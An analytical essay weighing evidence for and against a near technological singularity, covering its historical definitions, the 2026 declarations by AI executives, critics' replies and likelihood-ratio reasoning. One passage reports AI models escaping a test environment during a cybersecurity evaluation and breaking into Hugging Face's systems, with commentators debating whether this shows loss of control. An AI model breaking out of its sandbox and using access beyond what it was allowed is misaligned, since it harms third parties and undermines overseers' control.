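# Evidence for and against the technological singularity being near

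## What would it mean for the singularity to be near?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations stop giving sensible answers. By analogy, the technological singularity would be a date after which the usual ways of projecting the future stop working.

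Writers on the subject agree on roughly that much, but some emphasize the speed of change itself and others the arrival of minds greater than ours. The difference has come to matter in practice in 2026, because leading figures at several AI companies have announced that the singularity has begun, and they do not all seem to mean the same event.

### Five meanings of the word

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. The passage does not mention thinking machines. Ulam did not date the conversation, and because he was paraphrasing, it is hard to tell whether the word "singularity"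 was von Neumann's or his own.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then follow. His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and thought it would be the last invention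 people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the machine to the limits of human forecasting. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling" at the idea. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge thought would by itself bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He described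 four routes to superhuman intelligence. AI might achieve it, computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might join so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

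The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who brought the term to a general audience, expects people to merge with machines rather than fall behind them as in Good's account. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for the merging of human and machine intelligence. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, quotes an interview in which Kurzweil defines the singularity as people joining with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and becoming "much smarter".

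Economists have their own sense of the singularity, which is explosive growth. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, the percentage growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. An economy that grows at a constant percentage rate, however high, grows only exponentially and never becomes infinite at any date. Suppose instead that an economy doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to 40 years, by which time the formula has passed every finite number. Nobody expects real output to do that, since land and energy would run short first. The date only marks where the formula must fail, which is the original mathematical meaning of "singularity".

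### Why one fact can count both ways

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, complained that people were mixing these ideas together. He sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

He called Kurzweil's school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that these curves let us forecast fairly precisely when AI will arrive. He called Vinge's school the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will create a different kind of future. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing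 as well as it did.

Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the third school, Intelligence Explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a nuclear chain reaction grows only if each splitting atom splits, on average, more than one other. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, a chain dies out after an average of ten improvements, including the first. If the average is 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

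Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. That person contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by making any prediction about that period, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim by assuming that progress continues at the same pace once faster minds take over the work.

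The same evidence can therefore support one school's view and count against another's. Suppose AI systems take over most AI research, and measures of AI ability keep rising along the line that forecasters drew beforehand. That would support Kurzweil's view. It would be puzzling on Good's view, because the feedback should have bent the line upward. On Vinge's view, it would mean that the horizon still lay ahead, because the forecasts had been accurate. A sudden leap that no forecaster expected would reverse all three conclusions. Smooth progress *before* AI systems take over most AI research fits all three views, and Vinge himself based his dates largely on the steadiness of the hardware trend.

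### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

People often use three other terms interchangeably with "singularity", but they mean different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds, roughly Good's ultraintelligent machine. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human direction. If that process is fast and greatly increases capability, the result is an intelligence explosion. AGI could exist without an intelligence explosion if further gains proved too hard even for a million tireless researchers of human ability. Recursive self-improvement could also start before AGI, in a system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at law.

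AGI and the singularity are different enough that a person can believe the first has arrived and dismiss the second without contradiction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a podcast on 23 March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved, according to Shivam. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he has also dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up".

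Recursive self-improvement is the easiest of these terms to check. Shivam's claim that a system is either doing it or not seems too simple, because the loop has several parts and machines can take them over one at a time. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each turn requires training new models, and Forethought's researchers expect machines to take it over first. Chip production comes last because each turn of that loop requires building new factories. Even if better software alone could not sustain an explosion, combining it with better chip designs might.

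An intelligence explosion also does not have to go on forever. Muehlhauser (2012), answering a critic, said a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Physical limits above that level make no difference to humans. Shivam, by contrast, describes the step after AGI as self-improvement "without limit".

### What "near" would look like

"Near" also needs a date range, and a reasonable choice is the next ten years, from 2026 to 2036. That is enough time to build a few generations of chip factories and power stations, and short enough for today's systems and trends to be relevant evidence. By this standard, the human-level AI that Kurzweil predicts for 2029 is near, but the merger he predicts for 2045 is not, even if he is right.

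Each meaning implies different observations. Ulam's sentence implies only that technology and daily life keep changing faster, which a person in 1900 could also have reported. For Good's explosion, observers should see AI systems designing their successors, with each generation arriving sooner or improving by more than the last, and people's contribution shrinking towards nothing. They should also see AI surpass the best humans even in its weakest skills, since Good's definition covers *all* intellectual activities. For Kurzweil's merger, healthy people with implants or similar devices would reason measurably better than anyone without them. An economist would look for a growth rate that rises year after year, well beyond the range of past booms.

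Vinge's limit of prediction is the hardest to observe, because a failed forecast may simply reflect a bad forecaster. But he listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. Ideas would also spread faster. He thought the time a radical idea took to become commonplace had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that this impression might just come from getting older. He also described what would happen if the singularity were not coming. Hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate the complex work of chip design, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never "wake up".

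These observations need not come at the same time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone, including recursive self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* similarly argues that the effects will be delayed because companies have to redesign their work, governments have to build expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could therefore be under way for years while growth figures looked ordinary. Ordinary growth figures are strong evidence against the economists' singularity but weaker evidence against Good's.

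### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spoke first, posting in January that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. He posted "We are in the Singularity" again on 22 July. In another post, quoted by Axios, he gave as a reason that "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is true, and pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, but being superhuman at many things falls well short of Good's condition.

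Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, said in August that the world had entered the singularity as of 1 January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, claimed only that it was near. On 20 May, after Google's developer conference, he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he also described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

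Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew most of the replies when he said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defined the term as the moment when AI gets better than humans at generating results, which is none of the five meanings above. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told the newspaper that this point might have been reached, since models now solve mathematical problems that people cannot. Altman also spoke of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Taken literally, that conflicts with his claim that we are now in the singularity, because an exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate everywhere and no part of it marks a special moment.

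Altman had been more careful a year before. Fortune (2025) quotes his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity": "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." ("Takeoff" usually means the rapid climb from human-level to superhuman AI.) But Altman also found the world "much less weird" than it seemed it should be, and he predicted what 2026 and 2027 would probably bring, including systems that figure out novel insights. Nobody past Vinge's horizon could have made those predictions. Shivam points out that Altman claimed only a "larval version" of self-improvement, and said outright that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. In the essay, then, "singularity" meant a self-improvement loop that still included people, a qualification Altman left out of the podcast remark.

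Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most developed claim, in October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable (2026) quotes him as saying that "this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun" and "The singularity is here." He meant a loop across science as a whole, in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and those allow better AI. He tied this to an extreme scenario for American output, which puts him closest to the economists' sense. He did not claim that a singularity in Good's sense had begun. Some months earlier, in an on-stage conversation published as Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, he named 2028, when pressed, for recursive self-improvement. According to *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, a report by the Polish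 broadcaster TVN24, he thinks people still control AI but have only a few years left to put safeguards in place.

The speakers' statements deserve attention because they see models that outsiders have not seen, but they also sell those models. TVN24 mentions press reports that Anthropic is preparing to offer shares to the public in November, at a valuation that could reach two trillion dollars. Marcus adds that, as far as he knows, none of the people making the claim has defined the term. This criticism fits Musk's posts well enough, but it is unfair to Clark, whose later lecture at least described a mechanism.

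### The replies

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told Business Insider that he does not believe the threshold has been met, and that he doubts Altman believes it has. He cited Altman's statement a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a strong reply if the singularity is meant in Good's sense, because the explosion cannot have started while people do most of the designing, but it has little bearing on Clark's sense. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville objected, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is consistent with how Good and Vinge used the idea, but the conversation that Ulam recorded was entirely about rapid progress.

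The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comments The Week summarises, was more willing to leave the question open. He suggested that we might cross into the singularity as a traveller crosses the event horizon of a large black hole, noticing nothing although there is no longer any way back. If so, the fact that life still feels normal doesn't show that we haven't crossed, but anyone who says we have crossed could not tell either. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Using a present system is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because these systems lack continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring skills from their own work.

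Much of the argument over Altman's remark concerned a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and cited the breach as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge did not see it as proof. He told Fortune that the models never departed from the objective people had given them, which was to score as high as possible. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said more generally that AI systems "do not want anything", and Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said a genuine singularity would require, among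 other things, AI that sets its own goals.

Their reading of the breach looks right, but requiring the machine to have its own goals adds a condition that Good's intelligence explosion does not need. Good hoped that his ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a perfectly obedient machine would also set off the explosion if people told it to design its successor.

Marcus took the definitions one at a time. He wrote that technology has not escaped human control, because we can still switch it off, and in the Hugging Face case a person launched the test with the ordinary safeguards disabled. People have not merged with machines, and we can still see some way ahead. Employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring again, and the promised age of abundance has not come. His case against the claim that the singularity is already here is hard to fault, though the off-switch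 argument would weaken as more of the economy came to depend on the systems. It is less useful for judging whether the singularity is near. Marcus doubts that there will ever be one magic moment, and The Week quotes him as saying that if there is, it is "not one that's going to happen in this decade". This decade ends four years from now, so even he leaves most of the period to 2036 open.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter tried to show something stronger, that systems of the present kind cannot do what the singularity requires. They point out that a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which engineers set during training and then freeze, so a model in use cannot change them. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from the episode. To make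 a smarter one, people must start another training run, with fresh data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy.

That describes current practice fairly, but it does not rule out recursive self-improvement, because the theory never depended on a machine that rewrites itself. In Good's 1959 account, the machine designs a separate one, "an even better machine". Good (1962) proposed self-modification as a fallback. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Riemer and Peter take their definition from Vinge, but Vinge too wrote of the "creation of still more intelligent entities". A model with frozen weights can write the training code, produce the data and run the experiments for its successor, which will have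 different weights. Improvement can therefore continue across generations of models without any single model learning after it is trained.

Frozen weights would slow a singularity. Vinge cited a novel in which the great changes take a matter of hours, but changes can't happen that fast if every step needs a training run on scarce chips.

Riemer and Peter also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass us. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This counts against careless talk of AI "surpassing" us, but not against Good's definition, which compares machines and humans one activity at a time and requires the machine to win at all of them. It does help show how far AI is from meeting that definition.

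Their better point, made in passing, is that every improvement so far has been part of a training or engineering effort that people started. According to Axios, people in the leading laboratories still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. This is how the laboratories work in 2026, but investors are funding companies that aim to change it. One is Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, which is working on AI that improves itself and has received hundreds of millions of dollars. Discovery Loop, a startup that Jeff Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist to launch, plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures.

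## When is a new technology evidence that the singularity is near?

No laboratory has yet shown machines designing their own successors without human direction, so people who think the singularity is close have to argue from less direct signs, which they often present as lists. Alex Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist and investor, publishes such lists in his daily newsletter, The Innermost Loop. *Welcome to May 4, 2026* (2026) opens with the claim that the singularity "is being measured by the very minds it's about to outpace", then lists more than twenty news items. It reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, estimates that we are about 80% of the way to AGI, that an AI agent built by the company Harmonic has solved recently posed research problems in mathematics, and that humanoid robots have run kiosks for tourists in China. It also reports that a French toy spaniel has turned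 31, that Taiwanese women of about ninety are training with barbells, and that salmon exposed to cocaine swam roughly twice as far as usual.

Rational Optimist Society's *Has the singularity begun?* covers a more selective list of technologies, namely AI, solar power, fusion, DNA sequencing, robotaxis, delivery drones and rockets. It describes the same curve in all of them, a long flat line that ends in a "whoosh".

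Most of these items are probably sound as news. Whether they are evidence of a singularity depends on a comparison that neither list makes.

### How much one advance should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about the claim, however impressive it is.

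Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Good's intelligence explosion will begin by 2036. A company then unveils an advance that this person thinks had a 90% chance of appearing by now if the explosion will begin by 2036, and a 75% chance if it won't. Imagine 100 worlds that fit everything the person knew beforehand. The explosion begins by 2036 in 20 of them, and 18 of those contain the advance. Of the other 80, 60 also contain the advance. The explosion therefore begins by 2036 in 18 of the 78 worlds with the advance, so the estimate rises from 20% to about 23%.

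Odds make it easier to combine the evidence from several advances. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.30, which converts back to a probability of 0.30 / 1.30, or 23%. Each further independent advance multiplies the odds by another 1.2, so five advances multiply them by about 2.5.

| What the person learns | Probability if near | Probability if not near | Likelihood ratio | New estimate (from 20%) |
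|---|---|---|---|---|
| One such advance appears | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Five independent advances appear | 59% | 24% | 2.5 | 38% |
| Five products of one boom appear | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The single advance fails to appear | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Something rare in ordinary worlds appears | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

The third row assumes that an investment boom is 90% likely if the explosion is near and 75% likely if it is not, and that the boom leads to all five products in either case. The products are therefore no further evidence for someone who has already counted the boom. The same applies to much of Wissner-Gross's list. He reports a new valuation for the orbital data centre company Starcloud, plans for 52-metre data centres in Tokyo car parks, and record profits at Toto, a toilet maker that also makes components for chip factories. All three follow from the money now going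 into AI computing.

The fourth row is easy to forget because newsletters don't report advances that failed to appear. When an advance is likely whether or not the singularity is near, its failure to appear is stronger evidence than its appearance.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, because there are no past singularities to count. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes people ask how likely the advance would have been if the singularity were not near.

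### Four arguments from progress to a singularity

Writers who treat new technology as a sign use four arguments, often several at once.

The component argument holds that a singularity needs some part, that the part is advancing, and that the singularity is therefore closer. People have made this argument about computing power, humanoid robots, brain simulations and preserved brains. The arrival of a necessary part is evidence that a singularity is near, but the strength of that evidence is limited by how likely the part was to arrive anyway. Suppose the part had a 75% chance of arriving if no singularity was near. Even if it was certain to arrive if one was near, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, which would raise the probability of a near singularity from 20% to 25%.

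Computing power has already provided a test of this argument. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that hardware able to support roughly human-level performance would be available by 2010 (Vinge, 2008). In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) judged that hardware still seemed to be on track with Moravec's projection, since the largest machines had passed a million billion operations a second. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's power was about right, the hardware arrived on time, yet no human-level AI came with it. Vinge had allowed for this in 1993, when he wrote that the software would probably take many false starts and might need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

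According to the common-cause argument, one underlying acceleration drives every field, so progress in any of them is evidence about all of them. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known version. Rational Optimist Society says the trends "feed each other", with better AI bringing fusion sooner and fusion then powering AI.

The similar curves do not show that the singularity is near. Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate looks nearly flat and then steep on an ordinary graph. If a quantity doubles every two years, the last two years account for half its height wherever the graph ends. Some of the curves are also running totals, which can only go up. Waymo's robotaxis took 16 years to drive their first 100 million driverless miles and seven months to drive the next 100 million. But the fleet now drives nearly half a million miles a day, and at that pace it would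 cover another 100 million in about 200 days without adding a car.

The timing is also wrong, since solar panels have been getting cheaper since 1975, long before AI could have helped. Launch costs are an even clearer case. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, complained that putting a kilogram into low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, as it had in 1980. Over the same 27 years, doubling every two years would have multiplied transistor counts more than ten-thousandfold. If there was a general acceleration, it didn't lower launch costs in that period. The price fell when SpaceX solved a particular engineering problem, which was how to recover and reuse its rockets.

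The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked this way of reasoning from exponential growth in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), calling the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". In the same issue of the magazine, Vinge conceded that using trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment, and claimed only that they raise the possibility of a singularity. Nordmann's objection doesn't refute the claim that the trends feed each other, because researchers can check each link. Rational Optimist Society says that AI can now simulate in an afternoon plasma behaviour that used to take years of experiments to study. No fusion plant supplies a grid yet, but if these simulations bring a working plant forward by years, that will be evidence of a link between AI and fusion.

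The accumulation argument is that many advances arriving together are evidence that the singularity is near. Vinge said in 2010 that the developments felt like "not a trend, but an avalanche". He counted the broad range of projects that might lead to a singularity among the strongest arguments for one. Only one of them has to succeed. If four routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%. But Vinge had written in 1993 that three of his four routes (AI, networks and brain-computer interfaces) depend on better computer hardware. Routes that share a requirement can fail together, which lowers the combined chance towards 10%.

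Lists like Wissner-Gross's do not even have this structure, because most of the items are not routes to superhuman intelligence. Thousands of laboratories and companies issue news, so an editor can find twenty striking items on any day of any decade. In autumn 2026, Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, reviewed a much more relevant set. It included OpenAI's announcement that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and the attack by hundreds of AI agents on Hugging Face. Its author still wrote, "I don't know whether we're approaching a singularity".

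The surprise argument is that an advance came sooner than expected, so other advances may too. In *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report by IEEE Spectrum, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote that no program came close to describing what was going on in a picture. Chatbots can now do this, but Koch and Tononi didn't predict when a program would, so we can't tell whether it happened sooner than they expected.

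Yudkowsky generalized the argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), claiming that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists working on them. A reader of the discussion site MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. In IEEE Spectrum's report, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed other things that never arrived, including domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. Both kinds of error are common, so one technology arriving early is only weak evidence that the singularity is near. The evidence would be much stronger if the same people had made a series of dated forecasts and nearly all of them had been too slow.

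### The objections, and how well they hold

Critics of these lists often argue that an advance can be necessary for a singularity without being sufficient. Suppose a singularity needs five independent advances, each with an even chance of arriving by 2036. The chance of getting all five is about 3%. When one of them arrives, the chance doubles to about 6%, which is still low. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, made a related point to IEEE Spectrum. He said that evolution had given people much more than intellect, including hands, and that he could not see how machines would close the whole gap.

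But some parts are scarcer than others, and the last missing part can be nearly sufficient, so an advance should be judged by whether it removes a bottleneck. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, wrote in the same report that any true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. Language models have long since passed a four-year-old's language ability, so further progress in conversation is now little evidence that Brooks's AGI is near. A robot that could tie shoelaces and cut out paper shapes as readily as a child would be stronger evidence.

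Another objection is that people choose examples to fit their conclusion. This can happen at several stages, including the wording. On his blog, the economist Robin Hanson compared his contribution to the IEEE Spectrum issue with the last draft he submitted. In the draft, he wrote that our grandchildren's economy "may follow" an upheaval "just as dramatic" as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the printed version, he expected it to follow a "more dramatic" one. He called the printed version a bit too bold.

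Selection makes a list weaker evidence, but a biased editor can still report a true and important fact. Wissner-Gross also includes items that suggest the singularity is not near. Boston Dynamics was building four of its Atlas humanoids a month, though its owner Hyundai wanted tens of thousands. South Africa's communications minister had to withdraw a draft policy on AI because an AI had written it and invented academic sources. The way to avoid selection bias is to choose what to track before knowing the results, and then report all of it.

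Critics also say that a demonstration does not show that a capability is dependable. Rational Optimist Society writes that a Claude model can "reliably" complete tasks that take a human expert 14.5 hours. It names no source, but the number looks like a time horizon from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's usual time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time, and that success rate is too low to call reliable. The essay also says that in 2022 a fusion reactor at the National Ignition Facility in California produced more energy than it consumed. The facility is a laser laboratory, and the comparison counts only the laser energy that reached the fuel, not the much larger amount of electricity needed to fire the lasers.

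Demonstrations deserve some weight as evidence, because some demonstrated technologies become dependable quickly. According to Rational Optimist Society, Tesla's driving software needed a human to step in about every 15 miles in 2022 and now goes 2,800 miles between critical interventions. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would still have to take over about four times, but the nearly 200-fold improvement in four years is better evidence than any single trip.

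Many of the people who announce signs of a singularity profit from belief in it. Wissner-Gross says on his website that he has founded, advised and invested in more than 36 technology companies. Rational Optimist Society tells readers to "Invest accordingly" after describing the rise in computing power.

A claim can be true even if the speaker has a financial interest in it, but the interest makes the statement weaker evidence. Suppose an AI executive has a 95% chance of saying that AGI is close if it is, and a 90% chance of saying so if it is not. Hearing him say it should raise an estimate of 20% to only 21%. Statements are stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up by making them. According to Telling the Future, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow its improvement of AI, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned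 because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, though sincere people can be wrong about the future.

The most serious objection is that nobody lists what would count against a near singularity. Wissner-Gross reports that Musk's xAI was using 11% of its 550,000 Nvidia chips, compared with 43 to 46% at Meta and Google. He reads this as "a vast reservoir of latent compute", though it could also be a sign of poor engineering or weak demand. Had xAI been using every chip, he could have reported booming demand, so the number could not have counted against his view.

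Parzival makes predictions that are easier to check in *Math Solved. Zoos Cooked. Mind Upload By 2035*, the notes to a podcast interview. He expects AI to largely solve mathematics, coding and cybersecurity by 2027, and physics, chemistry and materials science between 2028 and 2031. "Solved" is a loose word, but if chemists are still making most of the discoveries in their field in 2032, he will have been wrong.

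### What Vinge proposed to watch for

Vinge described the signs of an approaching singularity in more detail than most believers, and he expected them to differ by route. His 2008 essay added Digital Gaia to the four routes he had described in 1993. In this route, the network of tiny processors built into everyday objects becomes in effect a superhuman being. For brain improvement, he expected drugs that sharpen the intellect to become a bigger issue than doping in sport. For closer links between people and computers, he pictured a display in front of the eyes that gives its wearer a kind of artificial intuition about the surroundings. Digital Gaia would be hard to deny, because the everyday world would become plainly strange. If humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, there might be no clear evidence, and people could keep arguing about whether it had happened.

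For AI, Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson in which the tasks that only people can do are land and the abilities of machines are a rising sea. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century it had shrunk to a group of islands. Vinge suggested asking whether any of the islands is safe from further flooding. This is a better question than how many new things machines can do, because a list of machine achievements grows every year even if machines still can't do the hardest human tasks.

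His 2007 talk considered the opposite case. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that would follow if nobody ever worked out how to write the software. Software engineers would still do the programming. Attempts to use more powerful hardware would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it, and large automation projects would go spectacularly wrong. His example was a bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers would lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers would put less effort into developing them, and Moore's law would fail even with no physical barrier in sight. People would have superb entertainment and enormous databases that no program could properly exploit.

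On the points that are easiest to check, 2026 does not look like the failure Vinge had in mind. According to Telling the Future, Anthropic reports that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May. Wissner-Gross cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the five largest data-centre operators will spend $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, so customers still want chips. This is decent evidence against Vinge's failure, but weaker evidence against other reasons the singularity might not be near. For example, further progress might become too expensive, or the spending on chips might be a bubble, which would look the same as lasting demand until it burst.

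Vinge also warned that the last step might come without notice. In 1993 he imagined the researchers caught off guard, protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a similar passage from 2008, in which one experiment out of many "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. Even if training runs rule out anything that fast, a lack of final warnings is, on this view, only weak evidence that the singularity is not near.

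### Would people recognise the sign?

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about how people react to evidence in a group. It draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting effort.

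A fire alarm lets people leave a building without fear of losing face, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that he couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. He argued that AGI will have no such signal, because people don't agree on any event that would make it acceptable to say that AGI is close.

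The record of past milestones supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that would show AGI to be imminent. Machines reached them, but no general agreement followed. It also gives a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the disagreement continued. The lack of agreement may also mean that some milestones were poor evidence. Chess turned out to need far less general ability than people had supposed, so those who refused to treat it as an alarm were right.

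Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AGI. She thinks a group stuck in this way can get free without one decisive signal. Events in 2026 partly support her view. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman backed his proposal and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Telling the Future. No single machine achievement had forced them to agree, and their statements made it much less embarrassing to worry aloud. Many people remain unconvinced, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

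If Yudkowsky is even partly right, experts would probably disagree even if a singularity were near, so their disagreement is only weak evidence that it is not. Public alarm is also weak evidence that one is near, since people take their cue from one another when they panic as well as when they stay calm.

### Tests for a sign

A new technology is weak evidence that the singularity is near if a more ordinary explanation accounts for it just as well. For example, the San Diego company Element Biosciences can now read a human genome for $100. The cost of sequencing has been falling steeply for 25 years, so a further fall was the most likely outcome whether or not the singularity is near.

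The development should also be relevant to a step still missing from a stated mechanism for reaching the singularity. A robot serving at a kiosk does not help machines design better machines. Harmonic's proofs are more relevant, because AI research also needs original reasoning. But a computer can check every line of a proof, which is not true of most ideas about how to build a better AI.

The technology should work repeatedly, at a stated success rate measured by someone other than the seller. It must also add to the evidence already counted. A new data centre, for example, adds nothing for someone who has already counted the investment boom. Somebody should also have written down beforehand which result would count for a near singularity and which would count against it.

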